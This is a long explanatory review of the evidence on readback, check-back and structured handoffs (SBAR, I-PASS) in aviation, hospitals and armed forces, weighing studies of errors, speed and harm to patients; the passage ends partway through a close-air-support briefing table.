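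Hearing an instruction twice gives the receiver a second chance to catch what he missed, while repeating it from memory draws only on what he has already retained, including any mistakes. But a second presentation doesn't always help. When the 60 children in another experiment by Jaroslawska and colleagues silently read each step after hearing it, they recited the sequence no better than after hearing it once, and they performed it worse.

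### Anaesthetists who repeated what they heard

An observational result from simulated hospital emergencies seems to contradict the grid experiments. Before each of 88 simulations, researchers gave nurses and anaesthetic assistants relevant facts about the patient. When a crisis developed, the team called an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. The researchers used video to find each time someone mentioned one of the facts to the anaesthetist, and noted whether the anaesthetist read it back, replied in another way or said nothing. Anaesthetists were 8.27 times more likely to know a fact they had read back than one they had not replied to, and 3.16 times more likely to know one they had answered in another way.

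The size of this difference depends on whether 8.27 is a ratio of probabilities or of odds. If it compares probabilities, the anaesthetists knew at most 12% of the facts they did not respond to. If it compares odds, as many statistical models do, the gap could be much smaller. For example, they could have known half of the facts they did not respond to and 89% of those they read back.

Neither reading shows that repeating a fact caused the anaesthetist to know it, because the researchers did not decide who would repeat what. An anaesthetist who is busy with the patient's breathing may not hear the nurse, which would explain both why he doesn't answer and why he doesn't learn the fact. Any spoken reply, even "OK", suggests that he was at least listening, so it is fairer to compare readback with other replies. The ratio is then about 2.6 rather than 8.27.

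Other differences could explain the remaining gap. An anaesthetist may repeat a drug allergy because it affects what he is about to do, and remember it for the same reason. The nurse may also have corrected a wrong repetition, in which case her check would explain the better recall. Some anaesthetists may also have better memories. *A systematic narrative review of the involvement of executive functions* describes such a pattern in 91 pilots. Those who scored higher on a test of working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use, read instructions back more accurately (a correlation of 0.42) and recalled more of the route (0.46). In such a group, good readback and good recall would tend to occur together even if speaking had no effect on memory.

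The two sets of results also concern different situations. The students sat at a screen with one task and had every reason to listen. An anaesthetist who walks into a crisis has to pick out one voice while treating the patient, and a duty to repeat each fact might make him stop and listen. He would also repeat only one fact at a time, and repeating short messages they had heard did not worsen the students' performance on the grid. Researchers could test whether the duty itself helps by randomly assigning some anaesthetists to read facts back and others to respond as they normally would.

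### Making readback cheaper for the receiver

Healy and Schneider advise limiting the number of commands in each message when receivers must read back. Bürki-Cohen recommends no more than three numerical items, since errors and requests for repeats may take more time than a longer clearance saves. Splitting a message can help. In one flight simulation, pilots gave more incorrect or partial readbacks after one message with four commands than after two messages with two each. Trimming words helps less, because the students' accuracy depended mainly on how many things they had to do.

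Written notes relieve memory more directly. According to the Beckman Institute (2006), a research institute at the University of Illinois, notepads improved pilots' readback accuracy by 10 to 15 percent in tests, and an electronic pad gave a similar gain. Daniel Morrow, a psychologist who worked on the research, said that notes were especially helpful to older pilots, though participants in the study he was describing only had to communicate. These gains are in readback, so they don't show how much better the pilots would have flown. But a pilot who reads from his notes doesn't rely on memory alone, and he can look at the same notes when he acts. Anderson's railway operators had a similar safeguard when they read back from the sheet the crew would use.

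Pilots can also reread text on a cockpit screen. The students in the grid task saw each written message only for as long as it would have taken to hear it, so their poor results are not good evidence against using text in the cockpit.

For long messages without such aids, the requester has to catch enough errors to make up for those that repetition adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that receivers carry out 20% of such messages wrongly when they stay silent and 25% when they repeat them. If every mistake shows up in the readback and every correction works, the requester must catch more than a fifth of the mistakes for readback to reduce errors. The controllers in the 2003–04 approach recordings corrected 30% of wrong numbers. At that rate, the receivers' errors would fall to 17.5%, but they would stay at 25% if the requester didn't listen.

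## Do check-backs reduce errors in hospitals?

Hospital staff usually repeat back one short order at a time, so they seldom face the memory load that made students on the grid do worse. Their difficulties are noise and speed. In an emergency, a nurse may give a drug within seconds of hearing the order, while several people are talking around the bed. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (Ryan, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 14% of healthcare professionals reported seeing a medication error caused by a misunderstood or misheard spoken order.

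### One drug order, step by step

Many American hospitals teach the check-back through TeamSTEPPS, a training programme that the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) developed with the Department of Defense. The American Hospital Association's *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2024) adds to the usual three-step loop by having the physician address the request to a named person and having that person report back after doing the task. This report is the only step from which the physician learns what actually happened.

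Suppose a physician wants an agitated trauma patient to have 100 milligrams of the anaesthetic ketamine, injected into a muscle (IM) rather than a vein (IV). The route matters because a dose that is suitable when injected into a muscle can be too large when injected into a vein.

| Step | What they say | Slip it can expose | Slip it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Maria, ketamine, one hundred milligrams, IM." | Nobody has taken the job, because Maria's silence now stands out. | The physician has chosen the wrong drug. |
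| Repeat-back | "Ketamine, one hundred milligrams, IM." | Maria misheard the name, dose or route. | Maria picks up the wrong vial afterwards. |
| Confirmation | "Correct." | The physician misspoke, and notices it on hearing the order again. | The physician says "correct" out of habit. |
| Report of completion | "Ketamine, one hundred, given IM." | Maria forgot the order, or gave something else. | She gave the wrong drug but believes she gave ketamine. |

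If the team discovers a mistake only in the last step, when a nurse reports having given the dose, the mistake has already reached the patient, but the team can still treat its effects. The report also stops a second nurse from repeating the dose.

A check-back works less well if the physician leaves something out. If the order is "Maria, give one hundred of ketamine", she can repeat it perfectly and still inject the drug into a vein, the usual route for trauma patients, when the physician intended another. The check-back exposes the gap only if she adds what she has assumed, as in "One hundred milligrams, IV?"

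Ryan and colleagues observed physicians at a large trauma centre in Milwaukee and found that most of their drug and blood orders were incomplete. Only 23 of 163 drug orders (14%) included the name, dose and route. Most of the others lacked the route, but 38% had no dose and 26% did not name the drug. A physician might say "Give another 50 mcg" and rely on the nurse to remember which drug. None of the 21 blood orders specified both the product and the blood type, and 11 specified neither.

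The hospital began the study after an order of this kind went wrong. A young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood, which can cause her immune system to attack the red cells of a baby in a later pregnancy. A nurse who repeated "hang a unit of blood" would have closed the loop without anyone mentioning the blood type.

For telephone orders, staff also write the order down before reading it back. AHRQ's *Tool*, a page of guidance on the check-back, gives an example in which a physician orders the antibiotic amoxicillin, 875 mg every 12 hours for 7 days. The nurse enters the order directly into the patient's chart and reads it back, and the physician says "Correct." Reading from the chart checks the copy that other staff will act on, as readback did for Anderson's train orders. But the example order doesn't name the patient, so this exchange would not reveal that the nurse had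 opened the wrong chart.

### What accreditors require

In the early 2000s, the Joint Commission, a private body then known as JCAHO that accredits most American hospitals, made read-back a national requirement for spoken and telephone orders and for critical test results. Critical results are so abnormal that someone must act on them quickly. Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement* describes how one health system applied the rule. The person taking a result by telephone gave a name or ID number and read back the patient's name, the test, the value and the units. The laboratory technician then recorded the read-back in the patient's report. Nurses wrote down each spoken order and read all of it back to the physician.

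The commission halved the number of its standards in a rewrite of its hospital requirements that took effect in January 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission cuts standards by 50% in sweeping overhaul* reports that one standard on verbal orders shrank from ten elements to a two-sentence description. The Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025), a briefing on the changes, lists three requirements for verbal orders, none of which mentions read-back. Hospitals must keep spoken medication orders to a minimum, allow only authorized staff to take verbal orders, and have the responsible practitioner date, time and authenticate every order.

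The new goal on critical results in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) doesn't mention read-back either. Hospitals must define which results are critical, who reports them to whom and how quickly, and check whether staff report them on time. The commission moved some details of its old rules into its guide for inspectors, so read-back may remain there as guidance. AHRQ still recommends it. Its *Section 2*, which explains the main TeamSTEPPS tools, advises staff to repeat back laboratory results they receive by telephone.

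### How often staff close the loop

In Milwaukee, a medical student stood within five feet of the team leader and noted whether anyone repeated each order aloud. Someone repeated 111 of 151 drug orders (74%) and 13 of 21 blood orders (62%).

These figures overstate how often a repetition could have prevented a mistake. Partway through the study, the researchers noticed that nurses often repeated the order after giving the drug or blood, and began recording the timing. In 34 of the 60 cases they timed, the repetition came afterwards. If those cases were typical, nurses repeated only about a third of drug orders in time to stop an error. A late repetition can serve as a report of completion, but the researchers never saw a nurse repeat an order both before and after carrying it out.

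Other studies use stricter definitions and find lower rates. El-Shafy and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop communication improves task completion in pediatric trauma resuscitation*, reviewed videos of 89 trauma cases at an American children's trauma centre. They counted a loop as closed only if the leader gave an audible order to a particular team member, the team member checked it back, and the leader acknowledged the reply.

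In *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, Walesby, Stanzani and colleagues (2025) filmed ten teams at a British veterinary hospital trying to resuscitate a model dog. They counted complete loops, in which the leader confirmed the reply, and incomplete ones, in which the leader didn't. The figure below comes from the teams' first full scenario, before any team had the training being tested.

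| Study | What counted as closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|
| El-Shafy and colleagues | Audible order to a particular person, check-back and acknowledgement | 26% of orders |
| Ryan and colleagues | Someone repeated the order, before or after carrying it out | 74% of drug orders, 62% of blood orders |
| Walesby and colleagues | The leader confirmed the receiver's reply | 50 of 129 replies (39%) |

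The veterinary figure leaves out requests that nobody answered, so the share of all requests with a complete loop must have been even lower. In most of these exchanges, the receiver replied but the leader didn't confirm. The receiver then can't tell whether the leader listened to the reply, just as a pilot can't tell whether a silent air traffic controller listened to a readback.

Most of what trauma teams say to each other is information rather than orders. In *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024) transcribed four real and four simulated trauma cases at a Swedish hospital and classified about 4,200 utterances. In the real cases, 64% concerned information, such as "He's on Warfarin" (a blood thinner), and 26% concerned tasks. The proportions were similar in the simulations, which gives some support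 to studying team communication this way. A check-back rule limited to orders would not cover the remark about warfarin, though missing it could be just as dangerous as mishearing a dose.

### Errors caught

The clearest evidence that read-back catches mistakes in hospitals comes from telephone calls made by laboratory staff. For *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (2004), Barenfanger and colleagues had laboratory staff at three healthcare organizations ask the people they called to repeat the message. The repetitions revealed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%).

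This study counted errors that the caller noticed, whereas the air traffic studies counted errors that analysts found on tape, so the true rate of wrong repetitions may have been higher than 3.5%. Staff in a read-back study also probably listened to the answers more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift.

The study measured errors caught, which supports two of the three claims about readback: repetitions revealed misunderstandings, and the callers noticed them. It doesn't show how many wrong treatments the corrections prevented, because it had no comparison group of calls without readback. Some people who misheard a result might have acted on the wrong value, but others would have seen the right one later in the patient's record.

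### Faster work

Two studies measured speed, and *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams* (Aaberg, Johannesen and colleagues, 2025) reviews both. In El-Shafy's videos, teams completed closed-loop orders "3.6 times sooner" than other orders (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.3). This number is a hazard ratio, meaning that at any given moment, a pending order was 3.6 times as likely to be the next one completed if it had a closed loop. The difference appeared for drugs, intravenous lines and laboratory tests but not clearly for intravenous fluids.

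Closing the loop may well speed up work, since a nurse who has repeated an order knows that the job is hers. But nobody was assigned to repeat orders, just as nobody was assigned to read facts back in the anaesthetists' simulated emergencies, and a nurse with free hands is more likely both to answer and to start at once. The definition of a closed loop also required the leader to address a particular person, which could save time even without a repetition. If nurses sometimes repeated an order as they finished it, as they did in Milwaukee, that would distort the comparison further, because finishing the work would have closed the loop.

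The other study, by Härgestam and colleagues (2016), observed 16 Swedish teams in a simulated case of severe blood loss. Teams whose leaders used closed loops were more likely to decide on surgery within 15 minutes. The hazard ratio was 3.88, but its confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 14.69, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one. Leaders who close loops may also be better organized in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

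### Knowledge and harm

Evidence on what staff know afterwards comes mainly from anaesthetists in simulated emergencies, and evidence on harm to patients is weaker still. Aaberg and colleagues searched three medical databases, most recently in February 2024, for studies linking how leaders of emergency hospital teams communicate to the teams' results. They found eight, all observational, five of them using simulations. These studies measured how well or how fast teams worked, not whether patients came to harm. The search did not cover telephone orders on ordinary wards, where check-backs might matter more because the physician can't see what the nurse does.

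Advocates of readback often argue from the causes of past accidents instead. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* (Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier review of nearly 150 operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. The review found a communication breakdown behind every wrong-patient case and almost half of the wrong-site cases. That is a good reason to try readback, but it doesn't show how many of these operations readback would have prevented. In some breakdowns nobody passes on the information, so there is nothing to repeat.

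A trial that measured harm would have to be very large. If one spoken drug order in 1,000 injured a patient and check-backs halved the risk, for example, researchers would need about 47,000 orders with check-backs and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Milwaukee team recorded 186 orders in 23 months. During that time the hospital had no further seriously harmful events in trauma resuscitation, even though none of the observed blood orders was complete.

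Medication errors are more common than injuries, so a trial that counted wrong drugs, doses and routes could be much smaller than one that counted injuries. Researchers could randomly assign hospital units to start check-back training at different times and have observers compare each order with what the patient received. They would also have to record whether staff repeated each order before giving the drug, since a unit could double its check-backs by repeating orders too late to prevent errors.

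### Time, reluctance and what to repeat

Staff most often object that check-backs take time. Prabhakar and colleagues surveyed surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians at Denver Health, a public hospital in Colorado, and 92 of the 180 people they invited replied. Of those, 84% agreed that readbacks would significantly reduce communication errors and improve safety, but 62% saw lack of time as a significant barrier. Nurses felt this most strongly, perhaps because they do most of the repeating.

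The American Hospital Association tells staff that closed-loop communication takes no more time and is likely to save some. El-Shafy's results are consistent with that claim but don't prove it. Repeating "ketamine, one hundred milligrams, IM" takes about three seconds, far less than fetching the wrong drug and going back for the right one. But the seconds add up if staff repeat everything, and repeating saves time only on the few orders that would have gone wrong.

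Noise is a more serious drawback, because each repetition makes the room louder and could drown out other orders. The trauma bays in Milwaukee can hold four patients at once, separated only by curtains, and the observer could not make out 22% of the drug orders from five feet away. But a nurse who can't hear an order also benefits most from repeating what she thinks it was. The studies do not show whether this benefit outweighs the added noise. Addressing one person by name should help, since then only that person needs to answer.

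Almost half of the Denver respondents (48%) thought that some of the surgical team would be reluctant to use readbacks. Resident physicians, who are still in training, were less convinced of the benefit than nurses and senior staff and less willing to attend a short course. The survey probably overstates the staff's overall enthusiasm, because the invitation explained the study's hypothesis and came from the office of a senior surgeon who was one of the researchers, and people with no interest in the subject could ignore it.

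Some staff who seem reluctant to use closed-loop communication may not understand it. Before the veterinary simulations, 30 of 33 staff said they knew what it was, but only four could describe its three parts. Five thought it meant asking yes-or-no questions. In Denver, 65% said surgical staff were already using readbacks appropriately, although the hospital then used them only for critical test results.

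Practice can get teams to close more loops, at least briefly. Walesby and colleagues randomly chose six of their ten teams to go through one scenario with a blindfolded leader, who had to rely on what people said. Those teams completed a median of 5.5 loops before the exercise and 9.5 in the next scenario, without blindfolds, while the median in the other four rose from 5 to 6.5. The share of replies that leaders confirmed rose from 37% to 55% in the teams that did the exercise and from 42% to 50% in the others. The researchers tested the teams straight after the exercise, so the gain may not have lasted. The trial measured how often teams closed loops, so it can't show whether they made fewer mistakes.

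Aviation has a standard list of what crews must read back, but hospitals have nothing comparable for spoken orders in an emergency. In a Denver survey, senior staff and nurses tended to agree that deciding what to read back was a barrier to readback. Their other answers don't help to narrow the choice, because at least 80% favoured readback in each of the four situations described: safety-critical tasks, handoffs between staff, counts of surgical instruments, and periods with several tasks under way.

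A hospital can write a short list of its own. In Milwaukee, a group of physicians, nurses, pharmacists and a safety specialist chose name, dose and route for drugs, and product and type for blood. They left out how often to give the drug, because orders during a resuscitation are always for a single immediate dose. The list should also have included the unit of the dose, since confusing micrograms with milligrams changes a dose a thousandfold. The researchers noticed during the study that physicians rarely gave the unit, and when they began to count, only 4 of 100 drug orders included it.

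A fixed list could also deal with the incomplete orders that simple repetition misses. If nurses had to say the drug name, dose, unit and route every time, they would notice when one was missing and have to ask about it or state their assumption for the physician to correct.

### Teach-back: when the receiver is a patient

NACHC's *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2023), written for community health centres, lists teach-back as a third kind of closed-loop communication, alongside the check-back and the call-out to the whole team. In teach-back, a patient explains the instructions in their own words. The clinician might ask, "How will you take these tablets when you get home?" If the answer is wrong, the clinician explains again and asks again.

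A patient may repeat "one tablet twice a day" exactly and still plan to take both tablets with breakfast. Catching this mistake early matters because patients follow the instructions at home, days later, where no clinician can notice and correct an error.

Researchers have tested teach-back more thoroughly than check-back, including in randomized trials. Griffey and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned patients leaving an emergency department to receive their instructions with or without teach-back (*The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions and satisfaction among emergency patients with limited health literacy*). Patients who had teach-back understood their medication, self-care and follow-up appointments better, but they did not rate their own understanding any higher than the other patients did. Patients evidently can't be relied on to report what they have misunderstood,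 so clinicians learn more by asking them to explain the instructions than by asking whether they understand.

That trial measured what patients knew soon after the conversation. A patient may understand the instructions on leaving hospital but forget them within a week, or remember them but be unable to pay for the tablets. *Teach-back: A systematic review of implementation and impacts* (Talevski and colleagues, 2020) covers 20 studies, 19 of which reported some improvement. The outcomes ranged from recall to quality of life and return visits to hospital. The studies varied considerably in quality and in what they tested, and some combined teach-back with other help, such as extra education or follow-up. The evidence that teach-back improves understanding is therefore stronger than the evidence that it keeps patients out of hospital by itself.

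## Do SBAR and other structured handoffs reduce harm to patients?

A handoff transfers responsibility for a patient, along with the information needed to continue the care. At the end of a shift, a physician may have to hand off half a dozen patients to a colleague in half an hour. Each handoff contains far more information than a drug order, so the receiver can't repeat all of it back. The person who gave it then goes home and can't see what the receiver does next. Many hospitals therefore have staff present the information in a set order, and some also ask the receiver to summarize what they heard.

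### What SBAR changes in a telephone call

The best-known format is SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation), which staff use for handoffs and urgent calls. It is usually traced to briefings on US Navy nuclear submarines, and Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, brought it into hospitals in the early 2000s.

Suppose a nurse rings the physician on call at three in the morning and says, "Hi, it's Ward Six. Mrs Hall isn't looking great. She's a bit breathless, so I thought you should know." The physician can't tell how ill Mrs Hall is or whether the nurse wants him to come. In SBAR form, the call might go like this:

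| Part | Question it answers | What the nurse says |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | What is happening? | "Dr Reed, it's Ana on Ward Six. Helen Hall in bed four has suddenly become short of breath." |
| Background | What led up to it? | "She's 68 and had a hip replacement two days ago. Her breathing was normal at midnight." |
| Assessment | What does the caller think is wrong? | "Her oxygen level is 86% and her pulse is 125. I think she may have a clot in her lung." |
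| Recommendation | What should happen next? | "I've put her on oxygen. I need you to see her now." |

Müller, Jürgens and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety*, list several advantages of SBAR. The caller can prepare, and the listener knows what is coming next. The last two parts, assessment and recommendation, also encourage a nurse to offer an opinion she might otherwise keep from a physician.

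The caller says all four parts of SBAR. The physician can still mishear 86% as 96% and answer "OK, thanks", because SBAR doesn't require him to repeat what he heard. The recommendation helps a little, because the nurse has asked for something definite and will notice if he doesn't agree to it. Some hospitals add a readback. A German version called ISBAR3 adds identification at the start and readback and risk at the end.

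### What the studies of SBAR measured

Müller and colleagues found 11 studies that tracked harm to patients when staff used SBAR. Eight compared the same place before and after staff began using it, and only one was a randomized trial. The studies covered 26 outcomes, from falls to deaths. Eight of the outcomes improved significantly, 11 improved but were not tested for significance, six did not change significantly and one got worse. The reviewers rated nine of the 11 studies as weak, so the evidence is weaker than this tally suggests.

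In the randomized trial, nursing homes used SBAR for telephone calls about residents taking the blood thinner warfarin, which needs careful dosing. Residents' clotting stayed in the target range 4.5% more of the time than in the comparison homes. Müller and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 3.1% to 8.7%, but the lower limit looks like a misprint for 0.3%, because such intervals are normally symmetrical around the estimate. Harm from warfarin did not clearly fall (odds ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.4).

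In the most striking result, unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions after nurses at one hospital began using SBAR to report deteriorating patients. Admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8 per 1,000, as one would expect if clearer calls brought help sooner. But this was a before-and-after study, so other changes at the hospital over the same period could also explain the fall in deaths.

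Studies in similar settings do not always agree. One study of nursing homes found fewer avoidable hospital admissions over six months, while another found no significant change over 20 months. Müller and colleagues suggest that staff may have used SBAR less over time. At a rehabilitation clinic, major falls decreased but total falls rose, possibly because staff had started reporting minor ones.

The reviewers call the evidence "moderate" in their abstract but its quality "low" in their discussion. "Low" is the better description. McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025) also chose it in *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, a review for AHRQ's patient safety series *Making Healthcare Safer IV*.

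McCarthy and colleagues also describe an earlier review of 28 controlled studies on whether people trained in SBAR use it. The large improvements were all in classrooms, and the gains on wards were small to moderate. Ten of the 28 studies reported clinical outcomes, but none of those also measured whether staff followed the format or communicated more clearly. If outcomes didn't improve in one of these studies, SBAR may not have helped, or staff may hardly have used it.

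In the German trial, physicians in seven intensive care wards used a checklist for ISBAR3, a version of SBAR with a readback, on a tablet during some periods and an unrelated checklist during others. Among 1,038 admissions, the researchers found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions to intensive care. The physicians had received only brief instructions on using the tablets, which may not have been enough to change how they talked to each other.

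A more recent study, *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients*, links an electronic SBAR form to fewer harmful events among children in one hospital. The form came with a scoring system for early signs of deterioration, and the study compared two separate periods without randomization.

### I-PASS and the receiver's summary

I-PASS gives the receiver a part in the handoff. An American research group set up in 2009 developed it for resident physicians. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. According to AHRQ, the speaker first classifies the patient as stable, unstable or a "watcher", meaning someone who might get worse. In the final step, the receiver summarizes what they heard, asks questions and restates the key actions.

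Suppose an outgoing physician hands over Leo, a four-year-old with asthma. She wants her colleague to examine him at midnight and to call intensive care if he needs his inhaler more often than every three hours. The colleague replies, "So Leo's the one to watch. I'll see him at midnight, and if he needs the inhaler more often than every two hours, I'll call intensive care." She can correct the two hours to three. She also learns that he understands why more frequent inhaler use would be a reason to call, which he might not have shown by repeating her words.

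The receiver chooses what goes into a summary, so if he leaves out the midnight examination, the clinician handing over can't tell whether he forgot it or thought it too obvious to mention. Restating every item on the action list, as AHRQ recommends, makes such a gap easier to notice. But if she forgets to mention that Leo is allergic to penicillin, even a perfect summary won't reveal the omission.

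Shahian, in the editorial *I-PASS handover system*, describes the synthesis step as closed-loop communication with a brief readback. He notes that handoffs have traditionally included neither this step nor contingency planning. Medical Xpress (2022), in a news report on I-PASS at a range of hospitals, states that receivers gave a high-quality synthesis 31% of the time before the training programme and 83% afterwards.

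### Fewer errors in nine hospitals

In a 2014 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff programme at nine hospitals that train paediatricians and compared 5,516 admissions before it with 5,224 afterwards. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning avoidable injuries caused by medical care, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

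These are large effects on outcomes that matter, and the researchers actively looked for errors. Nurses reviewed patients' records and collected daily error reports from residents, and physicians then classified each incident. But the hospitals had no comparison group, and their results varied. McCarthy and colleagues report that errors did not fall significantly at three sites and that one site had more errors afterwards.

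A later project introduced I-PASS at 16 hospitals, five of them community hospitals. Handoffs improved again, and staff reported 27% fewer adverse events, according to Shahian. This is weaker evidence than the 2014 count because the reports came from the clinicians themselves, who knew the programme was supposed to reduce harm.

### No change in six Argentine units

Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events*, tested a Spanish version of I-PASS in six paediatric intensive care units. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all units start without the programme and each adopts it at a randomly chosen date. During the changeover, the researchers could compare units that had adopted I-PASS with units that had not yet done so, which made them less likely to mistake a trend affecting all the units for an effect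 of the programme.

After the programme, physicians receiving a handoff summarized it adequately 87.6% of the time, up from 1.3% before. An observer was present at these handoffs, so the everyday rate may have been lower.

The estimated rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both with and without I-PASS. The rate ratio was 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.34, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of about a third. The 30% reduction from the 2014 study lies just outside that range.

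However, the two studies looked for harm in different ways. The Argentine reviewers searched medical records for signs of injury, such as a drug given to reverse an overdose. The largest category they found was infections caught in hospital, many of which a better handoff would do little to prevent. Also, some units had used I-PASS for only four months.

Shahian describes a second randomized trial, which covered eight intensive care units at two American teaching hospitals. Clinicians said a poor handoff had left them unprepared in 10.2% of cases before I-PASS and 7.2% afterwards. Length of stay, time on a ventilator and the need to reinsert a breathing tube did not change. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found improvements that lasted 18 months,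 but no significant change in readmissions.

Shahian does not think these results count against I-PASS. He argues that intensive care units are already careful, so better handoffs have less harm to prevent there. Hospitals also run many safety projects at once, which makes the effect of any one hard to isolate. Units waiting their turn in a trial may also start improving their handoffs early. He calls the evidence for I-PASS "overwhelming" and considers randomized trials a poor way to judge complex social change.

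His reasons explain how a useful programme could produce a null result. But if other safety projects can hide the effect of I-PASS in a trial, they can also reduce errors during a before-and-after study and make I-PASS look better than it is. This problem is more likely to affect the 2014 study than the Argentine trial, because the 2014 study had no units still waiting to adopt the programme to use as a comparison.

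McCarthy and colleagues rate the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderate, even though almost all of it comes from the programme's developers. They initially rated it low, then raised the rating partly because similar practices had helped in other fields, such as air travel. This is a weak reason in the case of readback, because the air traffic recordings provide very little evidence of how many wrong actions readback prevents.

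### How much credit belongs to confirmation?

Even if I-PASS reduces harm, the receiver's summary may not be the reason. The residents in the 2014 study also attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, senior physicians watched their handoffs and gave feedback, and a publicity campaign promoted the change. The Argentine programme also taught physicians the check-back, so they may have started repeating back other instructions too.

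Some of these changes could prevent misunderstandings before anyone has to catch them. According to Shahian, later studies at other hospitals found fewer interruptions during handoffs once staff used I-PASS. A physician who is interrupted less should mishear less. Better written notes may also help, and *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form halved communication errors.

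I-PASS can be roughly compared with its forerunner, which its developers first tried on two wards at Boston Children's Hospital. The forerunner used a different memory aid, SIGNOUT?, whose question mark stood for "Any questions?" This prompted receivers to ask about anything unclear but not to give a summary.

| Programme | Design | Last step | Preventable adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston pilot | Before and after, 2 wards | "Any questions?" | From 3.3 to 1.5 per 100 admissions |
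| I-PASS, 2014 | Before and after, 9 hospitals | Receiver's summary | From 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions |
| I-PASS in Argentina | Random start dates, 6 units | Receiver's summary | 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days with and without |

Medical errors of all kinds fell by 46% in the pilot, twice the reduction in the 2014 study. If the before-and-after figures are reliable, this suggests that a programme can achieve a large reduction without requiring a summary. It doesn't show that summaries are useless, because the pilot took place at a single hospital and also moved handoffs to a quiet room and combined separate handoffs into one for the whole team.

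The Argentine trial's results suggest the same. Adequate summaries went from very rare to routine, but preventable harm did not change. If summaries alone prevented a large share of the harm that reviewers could find in the records, that harm should have fallen somewhat, unless another part of the programme increased it.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in harm of more than half, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. If misunderstood handoffs caused a tenth of preventable harm and summaries caught half of the misunderstandings, harm would fall by 5%, from 60.4 to about 57.4 events per 1,000 patient-days. The trial could not have distinguished that from no change.

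According to Jorro-Barón and colleagues, errors in diagnosis, medical history and physical examination decreased in the 2014 study, while errors with medication and procedures did not. This pattern fits better with physicians passing on a fuller account of the patient than with summaries working mainly by catching wrong numbers, which would probably have reduced dosing mistakes. The fuller account could come from the earlier steps of I-PASS or from the questions and discussion that follow the summary.

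None of these studies compared I-PASS with and without its last step, the receiver's summary. The Argentine observers counted a summary as adequate if the receiver got everything right or needed only a small correction. Separate figures for these two groups would have been almost as useful as that comparison, because they would show how often a summary exposed a mistake, as the laboratory telephone study did for read-backs.

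The summary also takes time. In Argentina, each patient's handoff took 7.3 minutes with I-PASS and 6.0 without, although the whole session took no longer. Some staff in *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* wanted to save time by keeping the summary very short and leaving it until they had discussed every patient. That would make it a poorer check, because the receiver would have to remember several patients at once and might leave out details or attach them to the wrong patient.

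Hospitals that already use I-PASS could test fairly cheaply what the receiver's summary contributes. They could randomly assign shifts to hand over with or without it, keep the rest of the programme the same, and question the receivers about each patient an hour later. Observers could also count the corrections made during each handoff. This trial would measure what physicians know rather than harm to patients, but it would need far fewer patients, because physicians get facts wrong much more often than they injure someone as a result.

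## How do armed forces check that an order has been understood?

Armed forces choose the check to suit the order. If an order is short and depends on a number or a direction, the receiver repeats it exactly. If an order sets a goal but leaves the method open, the receiver explains their understanding of the goal and how they plan to reach it, much as a physician taking over a patient summarizes the case.

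### Orders to repeat exactly

On a US Navy ship, the officer directing the ship's movements might order "Right ten degrees rudder." The helmsman answers "Right ten degrees rudder, aye", turns the wheel, and reports when the rudder has reached ten degrees. The officer replies "Very well." Sailors handle engine orders the same way. The helmsman has no decision to make about method, so a paraphrase would add nothing. His second report confirms that he has carried out the order, like a nurse's report that she has given a drug. The Navy uses "left" and "right" for rudder orders and "port" and "starboard" for engine orders, so a sailor who catches only part of an order is less likely to mistake one kind for the other.

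Artillery crews usually can't see their targets, so an observer who can see them radios a call for fire to a fire direction centre, which works out how to aim the guns. He sends the call in three parts: who he is and what kind of mission he wants, then where the target is, then what it is and how he wants the guns to engage it. The centre repeats each part before he sends the next, so nobody has to remember the whole message at once. It then tells him which guns will fire and how many rounds, and he repeats that back. In a six-digit map reference, an error in the last digit of either half moves the target by at least 100 metres, and one in the first digit by at least 10 kilometres. A soldier who wants to hear something again says "say again" rather than "repeat", because "repeat" orders a gun crew to fire again.

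In close air support, aircraft attack enemy forces near friendly troops, and a controller on the ground tells the crew where to strike. According to ALSSA, a US military centre that writes procedures shared by the services, the controller turns the ground commander's intent into a nine-line brief, which lists the details of the attack in a fixed order. The details in the brief below are invented, but it follows the usual American rule about what the crew must repeat.

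| Line | What the controller gives | Must the crew repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start of the attack run | "Nickel" | No |
| 2. Heading to the target | 095 degrees | No |
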